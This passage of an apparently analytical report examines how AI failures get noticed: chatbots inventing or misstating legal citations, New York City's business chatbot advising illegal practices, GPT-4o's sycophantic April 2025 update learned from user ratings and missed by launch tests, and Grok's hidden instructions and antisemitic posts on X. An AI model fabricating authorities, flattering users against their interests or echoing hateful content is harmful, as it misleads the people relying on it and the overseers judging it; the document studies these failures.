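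Scientific papers offer a rough comparison, because their references can be checked in bulk with enough computing power. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them in screening. The proportion missed is probably lower in court, where opposing counsel can check citations, but courts are unlikely to catch everything.

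Ignorance explains the recent cases involving people who represent themselves better than those involving lawyers. People representing themselves often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and many go to court only once, so each year brings new people who have never heard the warning. Lawyers have heard it from their bar associations and the news. Some lawyers trusted products designed for their profession, which search a legal database before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which such products still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Of the 587 entries for American lawyers that Vaquill counted, only 117 name the tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

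Other lawyers knew about the problem and still filed fabricated citations. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the bank's lawyers found that the other side's opening brief cited six non-existent cases. The reply brief admitted "a serious error" but cited more fake cases, bringing the total to 23. Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation had done much the same with a corrected brief. These lawyers had good reason to check their citations and evidently did not, perhaps because they had left too little time.

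Knowing that chatbots fabricate citations can also fail to help someone who never opened one. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that an English prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and two judges found her explanation unsatisfactory. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the newspaper, which understood that the reference had come from an AI response generated during an internet search. Search engines now put machine-written text where lawyers have long expected to find links to documents, and a warning about ChatGPT does not obviously apply to that text.

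### Rarer errors are easier to miss

Better models reduced the problem at first. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton University study, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. The prompts asked for documents of the kind that had got people into trouble in court, and the answers contained more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked these up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another.

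GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25% of its citations, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57%. The increase from that GPT-4o release to GPT-5.1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These rates are minimums because the test did not count real cases that the model misquoted or misdescribed.

A lower rate of invented citations is better for users who check every citation, but it can mislead those who check only a few. If a quarter of all citations are invented, a user who looks up three from a draft has a 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, chance of hitting at least one fake, and soon learns to distrust the chatbot. At GPT-5.1's rate the chance is 18%, and at the best GPT-4o rate it is below 4%, so most users who try this will find nothing wrong and may stop checking. Yet at GPT-5.1's rate, a draft with ten citations has about an even chance of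 containing at least one fake, and after three clean lookups there is still a 38% chance that at least one of the other seven is invented. These figures treat each citation as independent, but the fakes probably cluster in obscure subjects, where the training data contains few real cases. Two successful lookups misled Schwartz in this way, even though most of what ChatGPT had given him was invented.

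Newer models' citations also take more work to check. Liu and colleagues found that these models put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. Later courts had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model. A judge may notice a fabricated case in a list of landmark decisions, but it is harder to spot among minor decisions because all the names are unfamiliar.

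The evidence conflicts on whether the models of 2026 still invent references. Gubailovsky (2026), in *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that repeated the prompts from 50 well-known papers on the quirks of language models. The newest models almost never invented references. But *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that 35.3% of responses from five models released that year were fabricated. The old prompts may have become too easy for new models, and the biomedical requests may have been unusually hard. Neither result is strong evidence about lawyers' drafts. The Princeton figures are the closest evidence, but they stop at the end of 2025.

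### Who notices

Avianca's lawyers found the fake citations because they had to answer the brief, stood to gain if its arguments failed, and could search a legal database. Four decisions from 2025 show how much detection depends on someone being in that position.

| Decision | Date | Who cited the false authority | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raven Investigations*, US Government Accountability Office | May 7, 2025 | A company without a lawyer | The office itself |
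| *Garner v. Kadince*, Utah Court of Appeals | May 22, 2025 | Lawyers | Their opponents |
| *Shahid v. Esaam*, Georgia Court of Appeals | June 30, 2025 | A lawyer, then the trial judge | The losing party, on appeal |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California Court of Appeal | September 12, 2025 | A lawyer | The appeal judges |

*Garner* is the simplest and resembles *Mata*. The opponents showed that one of the cited cases existed only in ChatGPT's answers. In *Raven*, which Charlotin also lists, the company protested to the office about a government contract and cited the office's own earlier decisions. Some of the citations had reference numbers that matched no decision. These were probably among the easiest fabrications to detect, because the office had the complete set of its decisions.

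In the Georgia case, a husband's lawyer cited cases that did not exist, and the trial judge signed an order that relied on two of them. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the appeal judges set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500. Belanger (2025), in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, described it as apparently the first known ruling in which a judge had sided with someone who seemed to be relying on AI-generated fakes. The error came to light because the wife appealed, but most people who lose in a trial court do not, and an order that nobody appeals may never be reviewed.

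*Noland* shows that opposing lawyers don't always catch fabrications either. The appeal judges found that 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were invented. They fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's legal costs, partly because the other side had not reported the fakes and seemed to have learned of them from the court. The opponents had the motive and means to check the quotations, but they could apparently answer the appeal without reading the cases closely.

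People without lawyers often lack the means to check citations. Liu and colleagues note that they seldom have access to the commercial databases, where a single query can cost up to $100, and that the official system for federal court records charges by the page. CourtListener is free but incomplete. In the Princeton tests, the researchers' searches there for 132 genuine citations returned nothing. A person who searches a free site for a ChatGPT citation and finds nothing therefore can't tell, like Schwartz, whether the case is invented or just missing from the database. Canada has a free public database with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that checking a case took only "a simple search", which American courts cannot assume.

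Self-represented people may make up a large share of Charlotin's American entries partly because opposing lawyers were checking their citations. When a tenant without a lawyer cites an invented case against a landlord who has one, the landlord's lawyer will probably look it up. If neither side has a lawyer, only the judge can catch it. Such disputes are common in family and small-claims courts, which also publish few decisions, so fabricated citations in these courts are the least likely to reach any list.

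### Names, words and meaning

Some chatbot errors in a single brief take much more effort to spot than others. Invented cases are the easiest to catch, altered quotations are harder, and misstatements of a court's holding (the point of law it decided) are the hardest.

Anyone with a complete database can expose an invented case within a minute by looking up the volume and page and finding a different case there, or none. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* calls this the easiest error to catch with verification tools, but adds that lawyers still miss it, judging by the number whom courts have punished.

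That lookup doesn't catch an altered quotation, because the case is real. The checker needs a reason to doubt the quotation, and then has to open the opinion and search for the exact words. For its tests, the Princeton team altered quotations by replacing one or two words with near-synonyms, and a change from "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions" would not make a reader suspicious. Scientific citations have a similar problem. In the biomedical study, the references that led to a real paper had the right journal 97.1% of the time but a correct list of authors only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and invented the rest.

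A misstated holding takes the most work to detect. The case exists and may concern the right area of law, but it does not support the claim. Checking this means reading and understanding the opinion, which takes legal training and perhaps an hour, and two lawyers may honestly disagree about what the opinion supports. Charlotin counts seven misrepresented cases in Mata, along with one false quotation and the ten invented cases that made it famous.

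Liu and colleagues tested whether software could take over the work. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, all written before ChatGPT existed, and had AI models look for them using search tools. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Page numbers are hard for software to check mainly because they often appear only in the commercial databases. Altered quotations were easier for GPT-5 to find than for a human reader, since software can easily compare two texts word by word. Only about 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, so a person would still have to look up every one.

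Models also often fail to report that no suitable case exists. Demir took test questions in which a model must pick the holding that a court had cited, removed the correct answer from 1,670 of them, and added the option "none of these". The six chatbot-style models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. A model that behaves this way and has a database to search will tend to cite a real case that does not support the point. This fits a federal appeals court's observation in February 2026, quoted in *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), that the problem often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. By Demir's count, 933 of 2,203 matters in Charlotin's list in October 2026 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

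That makes the recent fall in Charlotin's quarterly counts hard to interpret. Filings may contain fewer errors, as he believes. Or the models' errors may have shifted from invented cases, which any opponent can expose in a minute, to misread ones, which take an hour to expose and which courts have always seen from human lawyers. Either change would reduce the count, and both may be happening.

### New York City's business chatbot

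Legal advice without citations is even harder to check. In October 2023, New York City put a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about city rules. On March 29, 2024, more than five months later, The Markup, an investigative technology news organization, reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. It said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York.

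A housing lawyer or a union official could have recognized MyCity's errors at once, much as Kubacka recognized false references in her own field. But the chatbot was for people who did not know the rules. A landlord who got the answer about vouchers had no case name to look up and might well have been pleased with it. The tenant, who had a reason to object, never saw the conversation. In court, the rules put every brief in front of someone with an interest in attacking it, and Avianca's lawyers needed two weeks to catch the fabricated citations. Nobody checked MyCity's answers that way until reporters decided to test it.

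Publicity did not lead to a quick correction either. Mayor Eric Adams conceded the following week that some answers were wrong but defended the chatbot as a pilot project. The city kept it online with stronger disclaimers. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that he planned to shut it down.

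## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Users complained within about a day, and OpenAI withdrew the update within five days of its release. The complaints came quickly even though people seldom question praise and few can judge their own essays or business plans well enough to know when it is undeserved.

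### From release to rollback

OpenAI explained the episode twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. That Friday, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", in a post that Neowin (2025) reproduced. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", and the company later admitted that the notes had said too little.

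Staff monitored usage and feedback for the next two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Nerdschalk quotes a post in which Altman said on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users. The rollback reached all users by late that day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

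The first dated exchange about the fault after the release was on Friday. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that someone on X described the model as "feeling very yes-man like lately", and that Altman agreed and promised to fix it. The word "lately" suggests this person was thinking partly of an earlier version. On Sunday, about 48 hours after the announcement according to BGR, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". By Monday, The Decoder (2025) was reporting a wave of complaints on social media.

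### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

According to OpenAI's longer account, staff score the model's answers during post-training by combining several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

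A small change in the signals' weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points higher overall. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery whenever such a choice comes up. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI has not published its own.

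OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from retraining the model without the new signal. Later reporting supports the explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It is less clear whether training on user ratings was new. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on the ratings before, after collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first account describes such ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the April update may have been new in how directly it used them.

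Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy in general comes from people's preferences. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which compares eight models with human advice-givers, finds that the collections of preferred and rejected answers used in post-training implicitly reward sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models' sycophancy scores on the *ELEPHANT* test were 41% to 53% after learning only to predict text, 75% to 84% after training on example answers, and 74% to 88% after training on preferences. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

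That result is compatible with OpenAI's account. The small models learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, whereas OpenAI added ongoing ratings from its own users. Much of GPT-4o's ordinary agreeableness may have come from the example answers it was trained on, but the ratings could still explain why it became so much more agreeable in one week.

Training also made the fault hard to correct quickly. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Microsoft's web services during the Bing episode, said that sycophancy learned in training is in the model's weights and that instructions alone cannot remove it. OpenAI said its Sunday-night change to the system prompt had relieved much of the problem, but it still restored the older model. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) suspected that the change had deleted the line "Try to match the user's vibe", but OpenAI had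 not confirmed this.

### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use prepared questions to test abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as behavior in conversation. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and the safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

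OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had narrowed many candidates to a handful, and that the one they called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI judges an A/B test partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well on the test even if its answers had not improved.

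The remaining check was the judgment of OpenAI's staff, who talk to each new model before launch in sessions they call "vibe checks". OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion never entered the formal test results. The employees' account makes the error look more serious, because it means that people whose job was to judge the model's manner had identified the fault before the release.

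Managers weighed these misgivings against favorable test results and released the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let serious behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, to test some versions with volunteers first, and to explain even subtle updates.

### What users noticed

Many of the complaints came with screenshots. One person asked whether they were among the smartest and most impressive people alive, and ChatGPT said yes, citing their interest in Japanese kitchen knives, among other things. Josh Whiton sent a message full of deliberate misspellings asking ChatGPT to estimate his IQ, and it put him "easily in the 130-145 range". A Reddit user told ChatGPT about a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a novelty gift, and it called the idea genius.

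In several of these cases the user already knew the right answer. Rejecting the gift idea takes no business experience, and Whiton's message gives no reason to infer a high IQ. Such questions let any reader of a screenshot check a quality that is normally hard to judge, much as any reader could check the year in the *Avatar* conversation. Sharing the answers also revealed what no single conversation could, since a person whom ChatGPT calls exceptional may believe it until dozens of other people post the same compliment.

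Regular users could also compare the chatbot with how it had behaved a week earlier. The Star quotes ChatGPT's reply to what a Reddit user said was a draft of a school paper. The reply began, "Bro. This is incredible." Even if the draft was good, the tone was conspicuous. Not everyone got such extreme replies. When the Star's writer asked about being one of the smartest people alive, ChatGPT gave a more modest compliment, perhaps because OpenAI had already begun its corrections.

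According to OpenAI's longer account, the update also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These effects rarely appear in the surviving complaints. Someone in the middle of a quarrel is likely to welcome a chatbot that takes their side, and has nothing funny to share afterward. The delusions and crises that some people developed in long conversations with ChatGPT became widely known only later.

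### Earlier versions

Users had already complained about the version that OpenAI restored. It dated from March 27, when the company announced a GPT-4o that felt "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". On April 18, Craig Weiss called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met" in a post reproduced in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*. He wrote this a week before the April update and three weeks after the March one, so "suddenly" may mean that he was slow to notice or that OpenAI had made another, unannounced change. On April 22, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) linked the flattery to the March update and mentioned Reddit threads about it with thousands of upvotes.

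As early as October 2024, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, told the Financial Times that attempts to make ChatGPT less preachy had left it "maybe overly friendly". In February 2025, members of the model behavior team told The Verge that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise". After the April update, Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been mocking OpenAI's models for sycophancy for months. OpenAI had also been selecting for popularity. In its note on an August 2024 update, it said that users "tend to prefer" the new version, although it could not explain exactly how the answers differed.

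The measured lags therefore depend heavily on which update is considered to have introduced the problematic behavior. The table gives lags for both updates, counted from the first day of each release.

| | April update (from April 24) | March update (from March 27) |
|---|---|---|
| First report | about 1 day | 22 days or less |
| Public notice | 3–4 days | 26 days or less |
| Acknowledgement | 1 day (Altman's reply), 3 days (his own post) | 29–31 days |
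| Correction | 3 days (system prompt), 5 days (rollback complete) | 133 days, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default |

The last figure in the March column is uncertain, because OpenAI may have reduced the flattery in smaller steps. The company said in April that it was working on further fixes, but two weeks later Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back only as far as the March version, known internally as GG, because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding over earlier versions. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates also covered GG, so OpenAI had restored a version that its chief executive had just called sycophantic.

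Users noticed the earlier, milder flattery, but their complaints did not force a correction. Within one weekend, the April version produced answers absurd enough to make news, right after an announcement that gave people a reason to look for a difference. A gradual change produces fewer such answers, and users get used to each step before the next.

Reddit posts offer indirect evidence of a longer drift. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about feeling attached to the chatbot or treating it as a companion rose from 0.6% of the total in January 2023 to 3.8% in April 2025, with a faster rise after GPT-4o's release on May 13, 2024. The paper also presents a method for monitoring new posts as they arrive. Applied to posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, the method would have raised an alert on October 29,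 2024, six months before the rollback.

These posts record what people used ChatGPT for, and a rise in attachment could come from flattery, better conversation, or a new voice feature. The method for finding turning points considered only the dates of twelve major releases, so any turning point it found had to fall on one of them. The alert also depended on monitoring the right category. When the researchers used categories learned from the forum's first sixteen weeks, the method never raised an alert about therapy.

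### Measuring sycophancy afterward

The best evidence of a drift would come from asking every GPT-4o version the same questions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI has offered dates from November 20, 2024, so outsiders cannot retest the March or April version.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared a later version of GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, in 56 conversations of twenty turns each. Half took place in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and half through the API, the connection that programmers use. To make the conversations difficult, another model played a user caught up in conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Two research assistants rated the strength of each instance of overt praise or sycophancy from 1 to 3. In the ordinary interface, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 points per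 reply and GPT-5 averaged 0.78, about half as much. The assistants' ratings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the behaviors they graded, but the main results were the same whichever assistant's ratings were used.

GPT-4o scored higher through the API, at 1.98. This difference is a problem for the field because nearly all such research uses the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through the API. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One test described the same conflict from each side and counted a model as sycophantic if it told both people that they were not at fault. The consumer versions were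 generally more sycophantic than the API versions, and in the most extreme comparison the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.56 times as high. But DeepSeek sided with both people in 82.3% of pairs through the API and in only 43% through its consumer interface. A low score in a laboratory test may therefore be weak evidence about the chatbot that the public uses.

A score can also go out of date when a model changes without an announcement. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed.

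Developers now publish some of their own measurements of sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from about 4,000 automated investigations per model, which rate sycophancy from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and the later Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60. Such averages can hide higher levels in particular subjects. In a separate Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quotes, sycophancy was unusually common in conversations about spirituality (38%) and relationships (25%), where users have few ways to check whether agreement is deserved.

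### Complaints and ratings

Users in the A/B test had liked the model that other users denounced a few days later. ChatGPT's scale may partly explain the difference. If only one in a thousand of its 500 million weekly users hated the update, that was still half a million people, enough to fill social media with complaints, but their share would have been too small to show up in a test of average satisfaction. A rare fault in Bing had similarly not shown up in its ratings.

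Ratings can also be misleading when sycophancy is common, because a person may like each flattering answer but dislike a chatbot that keeps flattering them. Fortune quoted a comment that flattering answers probably win a side-by-side comparison, but that users hate flattery once it is everywhere. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, and OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It is not known whether the update's ratings ever became unfavorable. OpenAI wrote that it had watched "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback" over that weekend, but did not say whether the thumbs-up rate had fallen or staff had read the posts on X.

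Many people preferred the more flattering model even after months of use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts in about a week that complained about the new model, the removal of the old one or lost conversations. At least 406 of these involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI soon restored access to GPT-4o and kept it in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

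## Grok's extremist outputs, 2025–2026

Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI launched in November 2023, gives many of its answers publicly through an account on X, formerly Twitter. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) explains that users tag the account in a post and often get a short reply. By contrast, other people could see ChatGPT's flattery only after a user shared a private conversation.

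Grok had three serious failures between February and July 2025. Users noticed them within hours or days, and xAI acted soon after. The company was slower to deal with a post denying the Holocaust, and much slower to stop Grok from editing photographs to undress women, although people reported both problems early.

### An instruction to protect Musk, February 2025

Soon after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, users shared answers in which it said that Trump or Musk deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led xAI's engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the patch was a new line in the system prompt.

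Over the weekend of February 22 and 23, users found a different line in Grok 3's instructions. When they asked who spread the most misinformation, with the model's reasoning displayed, the reasoning included an instruction to ignore every source that accused Musk or Trump of spreading it. Latin Times (2025) reproduces a February 23 post quoting the line. TechCrunch (2025) got the same result once, but by that Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. Babuschkin confirmed the same day that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and said xAI had removed it as soon as users pointed it out. Euronews (2025) later asked Grok the same question, and Grok named Musk.

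xAI did not say when the employee made the change. Grok 3 had come out only that week, and on February 22 The Decoder was still describing answers in which it named Musk as the worst offender, so the line was probably a few days old at most. The model itself gave the instruction away. In a conversation that Euronews describes, it called Musk "a notable contender" in spite of the instruction, and then revealed the instruction to the user.

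On April 13 The Decoder found a similar change in Grok 2 and Grok 3. Both had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation and now answered that the biggest spreader was hard to identify. Rephrasing the question made no difference, which The Decoder took as a sign that xAI had changed the behavior on purpose. But it cited no leaked instruction this time, and without one outsiders could not date the change or show that it was deliberate.

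### Unprompted replies about South Africa, May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about the false claim, promoted by Musk, that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics, which Grok answered before discussing attacks on white farmers. Many users posted screenshots that day, CNBC Africa reports. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

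xAI first commented on Thursday evening, after the behavior had stopped. It said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Developers seldom publish such an exact introduction date. It puts the discovery lag at some hours and the lag to acknowledgement at about a day and a half. However, xAI disclosed neither the wording of the change nor the name of the person responsible, as *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* points out.

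In the same month, Grok questioned the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the same unauthorized change. An instruction about South Africa is an odd cause for a claim about the Holocaust, but outsiders could not check the explanation without seeing the instruction. The company promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could see later changes. It also promised stricter internal review and a 24-hour monitoring team, according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily.

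### July 2025: sixteen hours or four days

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and repeatedly used an antisemitic catchphrase about Jewish surnames. According to xAI's fullest explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the problem began at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, when an update to the code that supplies the reply bot brought back old instructions. These included directions to speak bluntly without fear of giving offense, reflect the tone of the post being answered, and keep replies engaging. xAI said these lines led the bot to echo hateful posts in a thread instead of refusing to go along with them. Its staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and ran experiments to find which lines were responsible. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

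By xAI's timing, the fault began at 11 PM Pacific and lasted 16 hours, ending at 6 PM Eastern the next day. That matches Czopek's timeline, in which a Grok reply disowned the earlier posts at about 6 PM Eastern. At about 7 PM, the Grok account posted that xAI was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to block hate speech. If xAI's timing is right, users discovered the fault within hours, and the company corrected it after 16 hours and acknowledged it after about 17.

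Several of Grok's replies came before July 7, the start date xAI gave. Musk announced the improved Grok on Friday, July 4. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes a July 5 reply in which Grok repeated an antisemitic trope about Jewish control of Hollywood studios. Ha (2025) covered such replies for TechCrunch on July 6 in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*. Gizmodo also covered them that day, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*.

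In the exchange that The Algemeiner describes, the user asked a leading question about whether a particular group was behind Hollywood's subversive themes. Grok might have given a bigoted answer to such a question before. But eWeek notes that in June it had described claims of Jewish control as antisemitic, so something had probably changed by July 5.

The best-known possible cause is the instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but it was also published too late. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that the instruction appeared in the public prompt at 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday, July 6, a day after the reply that Axios quotes. According to the article, xAI may have made other changes without publishing them. The company may have used the instruction before publishing it, or the improvement that Musk announced on Friday may have included something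 else.

The table gives the dates for all three episodes, with two versions for July. Clock times are Pacific.

| | February instruction | May replies | July posts, on xAI's account | July posts, if the fault began with the July 4 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction date | unknown, probably days before February 23 | May 14, 3:15 AM | July 7, about 11 PM | July 4 |
| First report | February 22–23 | May 14 | July 8 (within hours) | by July 6 (2 days or less) |
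| Public notice | February 23 | May 14 | July 8 (within hours) | July 6 in the technology press, July 8 generally (2–4 days) |
| Acknowledgement | February 23 | May 15, evening | July 8, about 4 PM (17 hours) | July 8 (4 days) |
| Correction | by February 23 | May 14 (within hours) | July 8, about 3 PM (16 hours) | July 8 (4 days) |

Both accounts of what happened in July may be partly right. An update around July 4 could have made Grok more likely to repeat antisemitic ideas, and the old instructions could then have made it far worse on the night of July 7. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council wrote on X that Grok had already used the catchphrase hundreds of times, and he blamed prompts from "a few days ago". xAI's explanation covers only the later, more extreme stage. A four-day lag would still be short, but it would mean xAI left the behavior in place for two days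 after journalists described it.

Critics also doubted xAI's explanation of the cause. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) quotes a post in which the historian Angus Johnston called it "easily falsified." He said that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok had introduced the antisemitism into a thread with no earlier bigoted posts and persisted while several users objected. An instruction to match the tone of a thread cannot explain that case, though the instructions to be blunt and engaging might.

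Musk also contradicted xAI's statement that the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model. On July 12, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, the instructions only triggered a tendency that Grok already had, as Patrick Hall's comments to NPR also suggested. In that case, users could not have reported the tendency sooner unless they had found another way to trigger it, and xAI could not be sure that deleting a few lines of instructions would remove it.

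### Why readers noticed within hours

A user who gets a hateful answer in a private chat may have asked for it and be pleased with it. Several of the people questioning Grok in July were plainly goading it, as 4chan users had goaded Tay. But Grok's replies were public, so strangers also read them, including people they insulted. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, condemned the posts on the day they spread. Turkey blocked Grok for insulting its president.

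Readers could check what Grok had said by opening the original post, until someone deleted it, and by tagging Grok themselves to ask something similar. The League ran its own brief tests before commenting. Musk's announcement had also given people a reason to look. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* (Belanger, 2025) describes users questioning Grok after July 4 to see whether they would notice the promised difference.

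Much less is known about Grok's private conversations during these episodes. X froze the public account on the evening of July 8, but people could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. This is consistent with xAI's statement that the fault was confined to the code behind the public bot, but also with xAI having acted first where the problem was most visible. A comparison of public and private answers from that day could have shown which explanation was right, but no account of the episode includes one.

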